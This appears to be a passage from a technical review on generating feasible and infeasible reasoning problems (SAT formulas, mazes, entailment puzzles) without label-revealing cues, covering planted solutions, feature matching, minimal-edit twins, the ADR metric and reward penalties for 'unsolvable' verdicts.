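A decoy is an edit that leaves an instance feasible but gives it the same marks as infeasible ones. If the generator makes triangle problems impossible by changing one side to 40, it can also write 40 into possible triangles, such as one with sides 12, 35 and 40. The number then no longer determines the label, so a model has to compare it with the other two sides. In a maze, the generator can add an obstacle that leaves a route to the exit open, placing it on the same kinds of cell as the obstacles that block the route in infeasible mazes.

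The counterpart to adding a contradictory clause to one formula is adding a clause to another that leaves it feasible. Always choosing a clause that agrees with a planted solution adds a little of the sign imbalance described earlier. A safer method is to apply the same kind of random edit to every formula and then label the result with a solver, so the type of edit can't depend on the label. Feasible and infeasible formulas may still differ in other ways, and far from the threshold most edits won't change the label, so one label may be rare.

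Decoys can introduce new cues. Suppose each infeasible formula contains a core of eight clauses on three variables, one for each sign pattern, and the generator gives each feasible formula a decoy with only seven of those clauses. Infeasible formulas then have eight clauses on these variables, while feasible formulas have seven. Repeating one of the seven clauses makes the counts equal, but then only feasible formulas contain a duplicate clause.

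Shuffling and renaming discard no data, so there is little reason to leave them out. Permuting a formula's clauses, the literals within a clause or the variable names doesn't change its label. Neither does swapping a variable with its negation everywhere, which hides a planted solution that always sets every variable to true. But these operations only remove cues that depend on order, names or overall signs. They don't change the size of the gap between how often a variable appears plain and how often it appears negated, so the average squared gap still reveals a naively planted solution.

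### Balancing planted solutions

Removing that cue requires changing how the generator draws clauses. Achlioptas and colleagues used a scheme from Jia and colleagues that gives each clause a weight of q^t, where t is the number of its literals that are true under the planted solution and q is below 1. This makes clauses with many true literals rarer, and the right q makes true and false literals equally common.

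| True literals | Sign patterns | Weight of each pattern | True minus false literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | q | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | q² | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | q³ | +3 |

The weighted sum of the last column has to be zero:

−3q + 3q² + 3q³ = 0.

Dividing by 3q gives

−1 + q + q² = 0,

and the positive solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. With a larger q, the signs point towards the planted solution on average. With a smaller q, they point away from it, which misleads solvers that search locally.

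Achlioptas and colleagues tested this with 2,000 planted and 2,000 uniformly random formulas at each setting, all with 10,000 variables. Their classifier, which used statistics from short WalkSAT runs, separated the two kinds with about 99% accuracy when q was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. At 0.618, its accuracy was between 49% and 50% at all three densities they tried. Although the misleading formulas were hard to solve, they were easy to recognise, apparently because WalkSAT left more clauses unsatisfied on them than on random formulas. Two published neural networks did no better than chance even after retraining, but this is weak evidence about q = 0.618 because they also failed at the values where the WalkSAT statistics gave 99%.

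Some information remains at q = 0.618. Of the clauses, 57% have one true literal, 35% have two and 7% have three, so two literals in the same clause have the same truth value under the planted solution only 38% of the time, compared with 50% in a uniformly random formula. A classifier can't check this directly because it doesn't know the solution, but a method that looks for one assignment that fits all the pairs at once might detect it. Achlioptas and colleagues leave open whether any efficient method can distinguish the two kinds of formula when they are large.

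An older scheme plants two opposite solutions, so every clause must contain at least one true and one false literal under each. This symmetry balances the signs, but two literals in a clause have the same truth value only a third of the time, so pairs carry more information than at q = 0.618.

Later generators control the mix of clauses more finely. *Community-based 3-SAT Formulas with a Predefined Solution* (2019) points out that these generators don't account for community structure, the tendency of some variables to share clauses mostly with each other. If a developer takes infeasible formulas from an industrial source with such communities and generates feasible ones with planted solutions but no communities, balancing the signs of the literals won't hide the difference.

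The infeasible half of Achlioptas and colleagues' data has a different weakness because they do not check its labels with a solver. They draw the clauses uniformly at density 5, the same density as the planted formulas, and label the resulting formulas infeasible based on a bound on the probability that such a formula has a solution.

A single assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and 5n clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^(5n) ≈ 1.026^n solutions on average. This number grows with n, so it can't show that solutions are rare. A sharper argument counts only the solutions in which no variable can change from false to true without breaking a clause. Every feasible formula has at least one of these, and their average number is roughly

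[(7/8)^5 × (2 − e^(−15/7))]^n ≈ 0.966^n.

The probability that a formula has any solution can't exceed this average. At 10,000 variables, this bound is around 10^−152, so a wrong label is practically impossible. At 100 variables, it is about 3%, which is too weak to rely on, but a solver can label formulas of that size in milliseconds. The method is therefore useful only for formulas far longer than most problems in language-model training. It also doesn't produce a refutation, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants the model to prove that a formula is infeasible.

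### Matching effort

Even at equal density, feasible and infeasible formulas can take a solver different amounts of work, as random formulas at the threshold do. To match this effort, the developer records how many conflicts the solver encounters on each instance and sorts the instances into wide bins, such as 1 to 10, 11 to 100 and 101 to 1,000. Each bin then gets equal numbers of feasible and infeasible instances, so a long search no longer suggests that a problem is infeasible.

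This works only if there are enough hard feasible instances, and planting a single solution in the simplest way doesn't supply them. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2005), Achlioptas, Jia and Moore found that such formulas were much easier for local search than feasible formulas obtained by filtering random ones. Formulas with two opposite planted solutions were about as hard as ordinary random formulas of the same size and density. Jia and colleagues' weighted formulas were also as hard as ordinary ones for DPLL solvers, which search systematically by guessing values and backtracking.

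Solver conflicts are only a rough proxy for a language model's effort, since Verma found no consistent relation between the two. It is more direct to let the model attempt each instance several times and match instances on the number of tokens it uses. The developer would have to repeat this during training, because the model's effort changes as it learns. Attempts that reach the token limit need their own bin containing both labels, because otherwise reaching the limit would predict the label.

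### Randomised problems in ScaleLogic

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleLogic, a generator that combines many of these precautions. Each problem lists facts and rules, followed by several candidate conclusions (four by default). Exactly one of them follows from the facts, and the model has to pick it.

The generator builds a proof for every candidate by working backwards from the conclusion, adding the rules and facts that support it. It leaves one proof intact and breaks the others by removing or altering a single axiom, meaning one of the given facts or rules. Wang and colleagues took several steps against shortcuts:

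- The generator draws the axiom to break uniformly from the proof tree, so that the break has no fixed place.
- Predicates are random five-letter strings, and the generator assigns them and the names of people afresh for each problem.
- In versions with negation, it adds or removes a "not" at random, in the same way for every appearance of a statement. A break can be either a removed axiom or a flipped sign.
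- It adds up to five distracting rules that don't change which conclusion follows.
- It shuffles the axioms and the candidates.

The multiple-choice format also helps. The intact and broken proofs are in the same prompt, so a model can't use the length of the text or the total number of rules to pick the right candidate.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels of 1,000 problems from every configuration with Z3 and found no errors. They did not report training a simple classifier to look for leftover cues, so the evidence against shortcuts comes mainly from the design. They also checked the reasoning of one trained model, which was correct in 1,768 of 2,000 attempts. In those correct attempts, 94.6% of the intermediate statements followed from the facts, and 89.4% of the final answers followed from the model's earlier statements. A model that only read surface cues would be unlikely to write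 such proofs, but the trained model could still use a cue to decide which candidate to try first.

The description of the generator suggests two features that a classifier could test. If every rule has two premises, a proof tree contains one more starting fact than it has rules. A break placed uniformly at random therefore falls on a starting fact more than half the time, and a model could find most breaks by checking only the facts. The sign flips may also reveal a break. The random flips in an intact proof change every appearance of a statement together, whereas a break changes only one, so the same statement can occur both with and without "not". In the version that has negation but not "or", that mismatch would suggest a broken proof. The model would still have to trace the mismatch to one of the candidates, so detecting it might save little work.

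### Why some features remain

A feature can reveal the label even when its average is the same for feasible and infeasible instances. If every feasible formula has a density of 4.2, while half the infeasible ones have a density of 4.0 and half have 4.4, the averages match but density determines the label. Binning solves this for a single feature, but features that are matched individually can still reveal the label in combination, like the variable and clause counts in the first section.

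The remedy is to match combinations of values. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) applied Shin and colleagues' rejection rule to several features at once, after dividing each value by 10 and dropping the remainder to reduce the number of combinations. This soon becomes impractical as features are added. Ten features with five bins each have almost ten million combinations, so most instances in a dataset of 100,000 would have no other instance to match.

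A common simplification in statistics is to match instances on the predicted probability of the label rather than on the features themselves. The developer trains the audit's classifier, groups the instances by their estimated probability of being infeasible, and keeps equal numbers of feasible and infeasible instances at each level. This balances all the classifier's features jointly if the estimates are exact, but otherwise balances only the patterns that the classifier learned.

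Zhang, Li and colleagues raise the main objection to all such methods, arguing that statistical features cannot all be removed from logic problems. They trained BERT on the facts-and-rules problems described in the previous section, using 560,000 examples from each of two generators. One draws the facts and rules, then computes the answer, much as a solver labels random formulas. The other assigns true or false to every statement, then draws facts and rules that agree with those values, much like a generator that plants solutions. Either generator can produce every problem in the set. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent by the number of deduction steps a problem requires.

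| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |
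| Rules first, matched | Rules first | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| Rules first, matched | Labels first | 99.6 | 99.6 | 93.1 | 68.1 |

For the matched data, Zhang, Li and colleagues balanced the "yes" and "no" answers for each number of rules. Simple binning, which discards the surplus answers, would keep 6,822 of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules, where 49.9% of the answers were "yes", but only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, where 92.7% were. To preserve the spread of rule counts as well, they generated ten times as many problems as they needed, 5.6 million in all, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. They balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data, because going up to 110 would have required generating more than 100 times as many.

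Matching this one feature raised accuracy on six-step problems from the other generator from 57.3% to 68.1%. The model trained on unmatched data scored 95.5% on unmatched problems but 88.3% on matched ones. The matched problems seem to be somewhat harder in themselves, since the model trained on matched data also did worse on them, at 94.4% compared with 97.0% on unmatched problems. This may account for part of the first model's drop, so Zhang, Li and colleagues go too far in saying that only that model's use of the rule count can explain it.

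Matching on more features quickly increases the number of instances the developer has to generate. If a share s of the instances in a bin has the rarer label, balancing the labels without shrinking the bin requires generating 1/(2s) times as many instances. Among problems with 15 facts, 9.2% had the answer "no", so the developer would have to generate about 5.5 times as many. Also restricting average rule length to a narrow range raised the factor to 20, and fixing the number of rules as well raised it to 55.6. These are lower bounds, since other combinations may be even more uneven.

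Zhang, Li and colleagues call joint removal computationally infeasible. At their generation speed, producing 55.6 times the data would take about 110 hours on one machine, which is easily practical for a developer. The main obstacles are that the data required grows with each added feature and that nobody will think of every feature. Their argument applies best to matching by selection from random problems, where more rules naturally make more statements provable. It applies less to methods that build examples of both labels together, such as minimal pairs. BERT had to answer in a single pass, without writing out any deductions, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to models that reason at length.

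Matching also changes which problems the model is given. In the density example, the infeasible formulas kept at densities below 4.0 and the feasible ones kept above 4.5 are unusual. A dense random formula is more likely to be feasible if its signs are unbalanced, so giving dense feasible formulas more weight may make sign balance a better predictor of the label than it was before matching. Matching on effort has a similar effect, because it favours feasible formulas with few solutions and infeasible ones with short refutations.

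Matching a dataset also removes real correlations, such as the one between density and infeasibility in random formulas, so training on it doesn't reward a model for using them. The resulting drop in accuracy on the original distribution can be small or absent. Zhang, Li and colleagues' model trained on matched data did slightly better than the one trained on unmatched data, even on the original distribution. When Shin and colleagues added 400,000 action-only programs with evenly spread lengths to their training data, accuracy on the usual test set fell from 73.5% to 71.8%.

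## Pairing each infeasible instance with a feasible twin

Matching balances only the features that someone has listed. With pairing, the developer gives every infeasible instance a feasible twin that differs from it by a minimal edit, such as one negated literal. The twins share almost all other features, including ones that nobody thought of, so pairing balances these features without discarding any data.

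### What pairing guarantees

If a feature has the same value in both twins of every pair, a rule that uses only that feature must give both twins the same verdict. Only one twin is feasible, so the verdict is right for one of them, and the rule's accuracy across all pairs is exactly 50%.

This holds for any collection of complete pairs and any rule, however complex. It also holds for combinations of unchanged features, which matching could not handle, because a combination of unchanged values is itself unchanged. A randomized rule is right half the time on average.

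If the edit changes the feature in a share c of the pairs, a rule can be right on both members of those pairs but on only one member of each other pair. Its accuracy can't exceed

c + (1 − c)/2 = ½ + c/2.

For example, Zhang and colleagues made some feasible twins by deleting a clause, which changes the clause count. If they had done this in one pair in ten, a rule based only on clause count could be at most 55% accurate.

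The guarantee therefore depends on what the edit changes.

| Edit | Stays the same | Can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Negate a literal | Numbers of variables and clauses, clause lengths, how often each variable appears | Number of negations, one variable's balance of signs, text length (by one minus sign in DIMACS) |
| Replace a variable in a clause | Number of clauses, clause lengths, number of negations | How often two variables appear, which variables share a clause |
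| Delete a clause | Number of variables in the header | Clause count, density, text length |
| Move an obstacle in a maze | Size, number of walls | Position of one wall |
| Change a number in a word problem | Wording | The number and possibly its length |

The edit also changes how much work the instance takes, so pairing doesn't stop a model from searching for a while and answering "infeasible" whenever it finds nothing.

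### The SR generator

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, designed the SR generator because it is easy to build satisfiability data that a network can label perfectly from "crude statistics". As described earlier, the generator adds random clauses until a solver reports that the formula has become infeasible. It then negates one literal in the last clause to make the twin. Here is a small example with three variables:

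| Step | Clause added | Solutions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | 6 |
| 2 | not x or z | 4 |
| 3 | not y or not z | 2 |
| 4 | x or not y or z | 1 |
| 5 | not x or y or not z | 0 |

After step 4, the only solution is x true, y false and z true. The fifth clause rules it out, so the generator stops and keeps the five clauses as the infeasible instance. For the twin, it can change the fifth clause to "not x or not y or not z". The old solution satisfies this clause because y is false.

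Negating any one literal in the last clause always makes the formula satisfiable. The formula had at least one solution before that clause was added and none after, so every earlier solution must make all the clause's literals false. Negating one of them makes the clause true under every earlier solution, so those solutions all satisfy the new formula.

In the full version, clauses vary in length and average slightly more than four literals. Selsam and colleagues kept two-literal clauses rare because too many make the formulas easy. Their main test set, SR(40), has formulas with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, and twins differ in one literal out of about a thousand.

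They first tried an LSTM, a network that processes its input as a sequence, and could not get its accuracy above 50% even on its own training set. This suggests that the formulas contained no cue that an LSTM learns easily. They may still have contained a cue, since the network may have been poor at learning anything from this input. Training it on similar formulas with a deliberately added cue would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

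Their own network, NeuroSAT, represents a formula as a graph with a node for every literal and every clause. Edges link each clause to its literals and each literal to its negation. The nodes exchange messages along the edges for 26 rounds, and the network then averages a vote from each literal to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. The order of the clauses and the names of the variables don't affect the result, so NeuroSAT can't use cues based on them.

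After training on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT classified 85% of the SR(40) formulas correctly (96% of the infeasible ones and 73% of the feasible ones). Selsam and colleagues could also extract a solution from the network's internal state for 70% of the feasible formulas, although they had trained it only on the labels. The twins worked as their designers had hoped, because the network learned to search for solutions.

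However, NeuroSAT did not learn to prove formulas infeasible. It predicted "infeasible" with low confidence until it found a solution, then switched to "feasible" with high confidence. On infeasible formulas, its confidence stayed low. Its 96% therefore comes from failing to find solutions, and the same behavior made it label 27% of the feasible formulas infeasible. A language model that behaved this way would output "no solution exists" when it had only failed to find one.

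In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) retrained NeuroSAT on several kinds of formula at two difficulty levels. The table gives its accuracy in percent on new formulas of the same kind and difficulty.

| Formulas | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| SR twins | 96.0 | 78.0 |
| Random, three literals per clause, near the threshold | 96.3 | 84.9 |
| Random, with community structure | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Cliques in graphs | 97.9 | 89.4 |
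| Vertex covers in graphs | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The easy SR formulas have 10 to 40 variables and the medium ones 40 to 200. According to *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, 96.0% is higher than the original 85% because Selsam and colleagues tested only formulas with exactly 40 variables, which are harder than smaller ones. Li and colleagues attribute the low score on the medium SR formulas to the single-literal difference between twins. The other kinds of formula lack such twins, so the higher scores on them could come from cues, but those formulas could also be easier to solve.

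### Scoring both members of a pair

Zhang and colleagues used twins to test existing language models. Their Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which a model labels both members correctly:

ADR = (1/M) Σ AᵢBᵢ.

Here M is the number of pairs. Aᵢ is 1 if the model calls the feasible member of pair i feasible and 0 otherwise, and Bᵢ is 1 if it calls the infeasible member infeasible and 0 otherwise. If r_F and r_I are the model's accuracies on the feasible and infeasible members, then

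max(0, r_F + r_I − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_F, r_I) ≤ (r_F + r_I)/2.

The last expression is ordinary accuracy on the paired data. The upper bound holds because a model can't be right on both members more often than on either one. The lower bound holds because each mistake affects only one pair, so the share of pairs with a mistake is at most (1 − r_F) + (1 − r_I). If the errors on the two members are independent, ADR is r_F × r_I. Otherwise, it differs from this product by the covariance of A and B.

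| Behaviour | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "feasible" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uses only features that the edit leaves unchanged, without chance | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flips a fair coin for each formula | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Calls a random 90% of formulas feasible | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Right on every feasible formula and 60% of infeasible ones | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| NeuroSAT on SR(40) | 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.73 |

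The range for NeuroSAT follows from the bounds.

Zhang and colleagues' main test used the low-density infeasible formulas and the three kinds of edit described earlier, with 70 pairs at each size. GPT-5 scored an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables, with a standard error of about 0.05. Most other models had an accuracy near 0.5 from 25 variables upwards, and their ADR often fell below 0.2, which is lower than coin flips would score. These models therefore tended to give both twins the same verdict, which their known bias towards "feasible" is enough to explain.

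At 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. A model must finish both runs to get a pair right, so ADR could not have exceeded 0.20 if every unfinished run had counted as wrong. The 0.35 must leave out at least some unfinished runs. If the test had the usual 70 pairs, GPT-5 completed at most 14. With 14 pairs the standard error is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with coin flips. The runs that finished may also have been the easier ones.

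A low ADR can come from a shortcut, a bias towards one verdict or guessing, and a model trained on leaky twins could score 1 by detecting whatever the edit changes, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in treating ADR as a direct measure of reasoning. Independent errors can also make ADR lower than accuracy. On pairs of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60, which Zhang and colleagues present as another case of accuracy overstating reasoning. But its accuracies on the two labels were about 0.76 and 0.78, so independent errors alone would give an ADR of 0.59.

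Any formula can be converted into a vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether a small enough set of vertices touches every edge of a graph. When the same pairs were converted this way, GPT-5's ADR was only about 0.27 on those with 25 variables. The conversion preserves every label, so GPT-5's success on the formulas depended partly on how the problem was written. But the graphs are also larger than the formulas, which alone could make them harder.

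GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model in the study, and models have improved greatly since. Results without pairs can still put an upper limit on ADR, because it can't exceed a model's accuracy on the weaker label. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned formulas into story puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini got 89.4% of all the puzzles right but 65.0% of the hard infeasible ones, so its ADR on pairs of similar difficulty could be at most 0.65. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that Llama3-70B got 52.6% of the hardest feasible formulas right but 15.9% of the infeasible ones, 80% of which it called feasible. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 Pro had a perfect pass rate up to the sixth level of difficulty, while most models began to fail at the third. That test had no twins, so it doesn't give an ADR for GPT-5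 Pro.

### Balancing the parts of an instance

Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, balanced the labels without making small edits. Their task is to decide whether formula A entails formula B. A entails B if B is true under every assignment that makes A true, so the task is equivalent to deciding whether "A and not B" is infeasible. They computed the labels with a satisfiability solver.

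Their generator looks for two formulas A₁ and A₂ and two formulas B₁ and B₂ such that each A entails the B with the same number but not the other one. Their own example is:

| | B₁: p or q | B₂: not q |
|---|---|---|
| A₁: p | entails | doesn't entail |
| A₂: not p and not q | doesn't entail | entails |

The four formulas make four problems, and each formula appears once with each label. As with twins, a classifier that reads only A or only B is therefore right on exactly half of the four problems. Evans and colleagues used such classifiers to check their generator.

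They also measured what happens if a program simply samples entailing and non-entailing pairs in equal numbers.

| Average over the dataset | Simple sampling: entailed | Simple sampling: not entailed | Four-way: entailed | Four-way: not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A with "and" as the outermost operator | 35% | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| Share of B with "and" as the outermost operator | 13% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
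| Assignments that satisfy A | 3.7 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Variables in B that are missing from A | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.60 |

The four-way design makes every statistic of a single formula identical for the two labels. The last row still differs because it compares A with B, and the design doesn't balance the relation between them. A small network that received only the average of the symbols on each side, without their order, scored 57.1% on the standard test set, and a linear version scored 51.4%. The average shows roughly which variables occurred on each side, so the missing variables may account for some of the small network's success.

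This scheme suits any problem with two blocks of constraints. For instance, a developer could cut mazes into left and right halves and look for two left halves and two right halves where each half connects with only one of the two opposite halves. Each half would then appear equally often in feasible and infeasible mazes. A model could still compare the openings along the cut, so the developer should vary the openings and block some routes deeper inside a half.

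### How twins still leak

The leak from deleting a clause is the easiest to fix, because deletion is never necessary. If deleting a clause makes an infeasible formula feasible, any solution of the shortened formula must make every literal in that clause false, since otherwise it would also solve the original formula. Keeping the clause and negating any one of its literals therefore also gives a feasible formula, with the clause count unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' procedure negated a literal in a randomly chosen clause, which may be why it sometimes needed the other edits. A developer can instead try deleting each clause on its own, find one whose removal makes the formula feasible, and negate a literal in that clause rather than delete it.

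Another weakness of the SR generator is that it puts the edited clause last. It does so in both twins, so the position alone doesn't distinguish them, but a model can learn to look there. In the small example, the first four clauses contain x and z more often plain than negated, and y more often negated. The last clause of the infeasible formula has the rarer sign for all three variables, whereas the twin's has the more common sign for y. In larger formulas this is probably only a tendency, which arises because solutions tend to agree with the more common signs and the last clause of the infeasible formula has to contradict every solution of the earlier clauses. Shuffling the clauses hides the edited one. Both twins should get the same shuffle and the same new variable names, so that features based on order and names still have equal values within each pair.

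If every pair is made by editing an infeasible instance into a feasible one, a model can learn to detect the edit instead of feasibility. Suppose a generator writes formulas with equal numbers of plain and negated literals, then negates one literal in each infeasible formula to make its feasible twin. Every formula with unequal numbers is then feasible, and a model can reach 100% accuracy by counting negated literals. Starting half the pairs from a feasible formula and half from an infeasible one makes edited formulas equally common in both classes. Making a feasible formula infeasible with one negation is harder, because the changed clause has to rule out every solution, so this works mainly for formulas with few solutions. Where it fails, the infeasible formulas can instead be given decoy edits that leave them infeasible.

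In two of their test sets, one with the largest formulas and one with 100 textbook problems, Evans and colleagues altered B in true entailments until the entailment failed, and made no edits in the other direction. The network that received only averaged symbols scored 49.9% on the large formulas. That score doesn't rule out that the edits leak the answer, because the network had trained on the four-way data and never had a chance to learn what altered formulas look like.

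As noted for feature classifiers, splitting twins between the training and test data can hide a cue, so the developer should assign both twins to the same set. Copies of a formula that differ only in variable names shouldn't be split either. Evans and colleagues removed such copies from the test data by rewriting every formula in a form that doesn't depend on the names and deleting test formulas that matched a training formula.

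Filtering can also break pairs. Developers may discard instances that exceed a length limit, time out or are too easy for the model. If a filter removes the feasible twin and keeps the infeasible one, all the features they shared can help the model predict infeasibility again. A filter that removes one twin should also remove the other.

Twins that differ by one literal can leak the label even when none of these problems occurs. Selsam and colleagues showed this with a second dataset, in which every infeasible formula contains one of three fixed cores of three to nine clauses. The generator starts with a core made feasible by negating one literal, and adds random clauses until the formula becomes infeasible. It then negates a literal in the last clause to get the feasible instance, and restores the original core to get the infeasible twin.

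NeuroSAT's architecture reached 100% accuracy on this data. Inspection suggested that it had learned to recognise the three cores, and Selsam and colleagues warn that it may be "simply memorizing a collection of specific subgraphs". Finding a complete core is a valid proof of infeasibility, but the network would have no basis for classifying a formula as infeasible if its contradiction took another form. The guarantee doesn't help here, because the edit changes the feature that the network uses. The remedy is to let contradictions arise from random clauses, as in the original SR generator, or at least to draw cores from a large and varied supply and reserve some kinds for testing.

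### Twins lie at the edge of feasibility

Editing one clause of an infeasible formula can produce a feasible twin only if some assignment violates exactly one of the formula's clauses, because the twin's solution must still satisfy every clause that wasn't edited. A formula with two contradictions that share no clause has no such twin, because one edit can't repair both.

Infeasible formulas well above the threshold density rarely qualify. For random formulas with 100 variables and 600 three-literal clauses, the average number of assignments that violate at most one clause is

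2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰ × (1 + 600/7) ≈ 0.0018.

Fewer than 1 in 500 of these formulas can therefore have a one-clause twin. Zhang and colleagues found a twin for each of their infeasible formulas, but those had densities of 4.0 or less.

The feasible twins are unusual too. In an SR twin, every variable in the last clause has the same value in all solutions, because every solution makes the original version of that clause false. An ordinary problem with many solutions may have no variable whose value is fixed. A model trained only on these pairs would see few problems that are easy to solve and few whose contradictions are obvious or numerous. It might search needlessly long on ordinary problems, or misjudge how often a first attempt should succeed.

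The evidence on transfer is fairly encouraging, though it comes from graph networks. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of formula usually did poorly on others, but training on SR formulas transferred better than training on the rest. Selsam and colleagues ran NeuroSAT on formulas that encode graph problems, such as colouring and finding cliques. These formulas had over two and a half times as many clauses as the SR(40) formulas. After 512 rounds of messages, solutions could be recovered from the network's internal state for 85% of the 4,888 formulas tested. Selsam and colleagues had removed the infeasible formulas beforehand, so the test doesn't show whether NeuroSAT's "infeasible" verdicts would have been reliable.

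Twins can also be too hard to learn from at first. A model that gives both members of every pair the same verdict is right 50% of the time, so rewarding correct verdicts doesn't favour either verdict. Starting with small formulas helps a model get some pairs right by actual search. Selsam and colleagues included formulas with as few as 10 variables to speed up training. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* used a curriculum for networks that learned from labels alone, but did not need one for networks that learned to produce solutions.

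A developer can also mix twins with ordinary instances labelled by a solver. These supply the easy solutions and large contradictions that twins lack, but the 50% guarantee doesn't cover them. The developer needs to match and audit them separately, because pooled results could hide a cue that occurs only in the ordinary instances.

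## Choosing the ratio of feasible to infeasible instances

Pairing fixes the ratio of feasible to infeasible instances at one to one. A developer who adds ordinary instances, or doesn't pair at all, has to choose the ratio. The choice matters even if the data contain no cue, because a model that can't distinguish feasible from infeasible instances can still raise its reward by always giving whichever answer scores higher on average.

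The ratio should also be the same in every family, because otherwise a model can use the family to predict the label. In the training data of Peng and colleagues, the number puzzles, graph problems and Hitori grids are evenly split, but there are 100 feasible and 59 infeasible mazes, and 50 feasible and 32 infeasible competition problems. A model that recognises only the family can therefore reach a balanced accuracy of about 56%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

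### When an attempt pays

Peng and colleagues' training method, UnsolvableRL, gives a reward of 1 for correct solutions and correct "unsolvable" verdicts, and 0 for wrong solutions. Wrongly calling a feasible instance unsolvable earns ρ, which is zero or negative. The first section quoted the decision rule that follows from these rewards. In that rule, ε is the chance that the model solves a feasible instance, and p is the probability it assigns to the instance being infeasible.

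An attempt earns (1 − p)ε on average and the verdict "unsolvable" earns p + (1 − p)ρ, so the attempt pays more if

(1 − p)ε > p + (1 − p)ρ.

Moving the ρ term to the left and dividing by 1 − p gives

ε − ρ > p/(1 − p),

which is equivalent to the rule:

p < (ε − ρ)/(1 + ε − ρ).

With ε = 0.1 and no penalty, the limit is 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.09, so the model should attempt a problem only if it estimates at least a 91% chance that a solution exists. With ρ = −0.5, the limit rises to the 0.375 calculated earlier.

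If a model has no information about an instance, its best estimate of p is the share of infeasible instances in the data. The right side of the second inequality is then the ratio of infeasible to feasible instances.

| Infeasible share | Ratio of infeasible to feasible | Solving rate needed, no penalty | Solving rate needed, ρ = −0.5 | ρ needed if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 11% | none | −0.01 |
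| 30% | 0.43 | 43% | none | −0.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | impossible | 50% | −0.90 |
| 70% | 2.33 | impossible | impossible | −2.23 |

If half the problems are feasible and a model solves one in ten of those, the penalty for falsely calling a problem unsolvable must be harsher than −0.9 before attempting problems earns more reward than calling them unsolvable. Peng and colleagues do not give this figure, but it follows from their formula. The figure leaves out the reward of λ(τ − β) that their model can earn by answering "beyond my capabilities". Here β is the share of sampled responses to the problem that are correct, τ is a target that rises towards 1 during training, and λ is a constant. A model that seldom succeeds can collect this reward instead of falsely calling problems unsolvable, so a smaller penalty may be enough in their set-up.

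### What the data and the penalty each do

Peng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with and without infeasible data, and with and without the penalty. Their training set has 348 feasible and 289 infeasible instances. The table gives results in percent after 120 training steps, averaged over the problem families.

| Training data | ρ | 4B: feasible solved | 4B: infeasible recognised | 1.7B: feasible solved | 1.7B: infeasible recognised |
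|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 43.4 | 38.8 | 23.0 | 41.7 |
| Feasible only | 0 | 57.7 | 62.6 | 22.2 | 68.8 |
| Feasible only | −0.5 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Both | 0 | 60.6 | 84.8 | 21.6 | 85.0 |
| Both | −0.5 | 62.6 | 81.5 | 24.2 | 74.2 |

When every training problem is feasible, the verdict "unsolvable" is always wrong, so a penalty can only teach the model to stop giving it. The smaller model's rate of recognizing infeasible problems fell from 68.8% to 4.2% under this setup. With infeasible problems in the data, the same penalty lowered the larger model's recognition rate by 3.3 points and raised its score on feasible problems by 2 points.

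The larger model's recognition rate rose by more than 20 points when it was trained on feasible data alone, so Peng and colleagues go too far in concluding that models can't learn to detect infeasible problems without infeasible training data. Part of this rise may come from the model saying "unsolvable" more often overall, which scored no worse than a wrong solution when there was no penalty.

They also varied the size of the penalty for the larger model, averaging two runs of 40 steps. Increasing the penalty from −0.5 to −2 lowered the recognition rate from 75.8% to 69.4% and raised the solving rate only from 47.0% to 47.9%. Recognition stayed at 98% on both kinds of graph problem, but fell from 91% to 71% on easy mazes and from 41% to 22% on Hitori. This pattern fits the decision rule. At ε = 0.1 and a penalty of −2, the model should answer "unsolvable" only if its belief that the problem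 is unsolvable exceeds 0.68, and a dead end in a graph probably raises its belief above that threshold.

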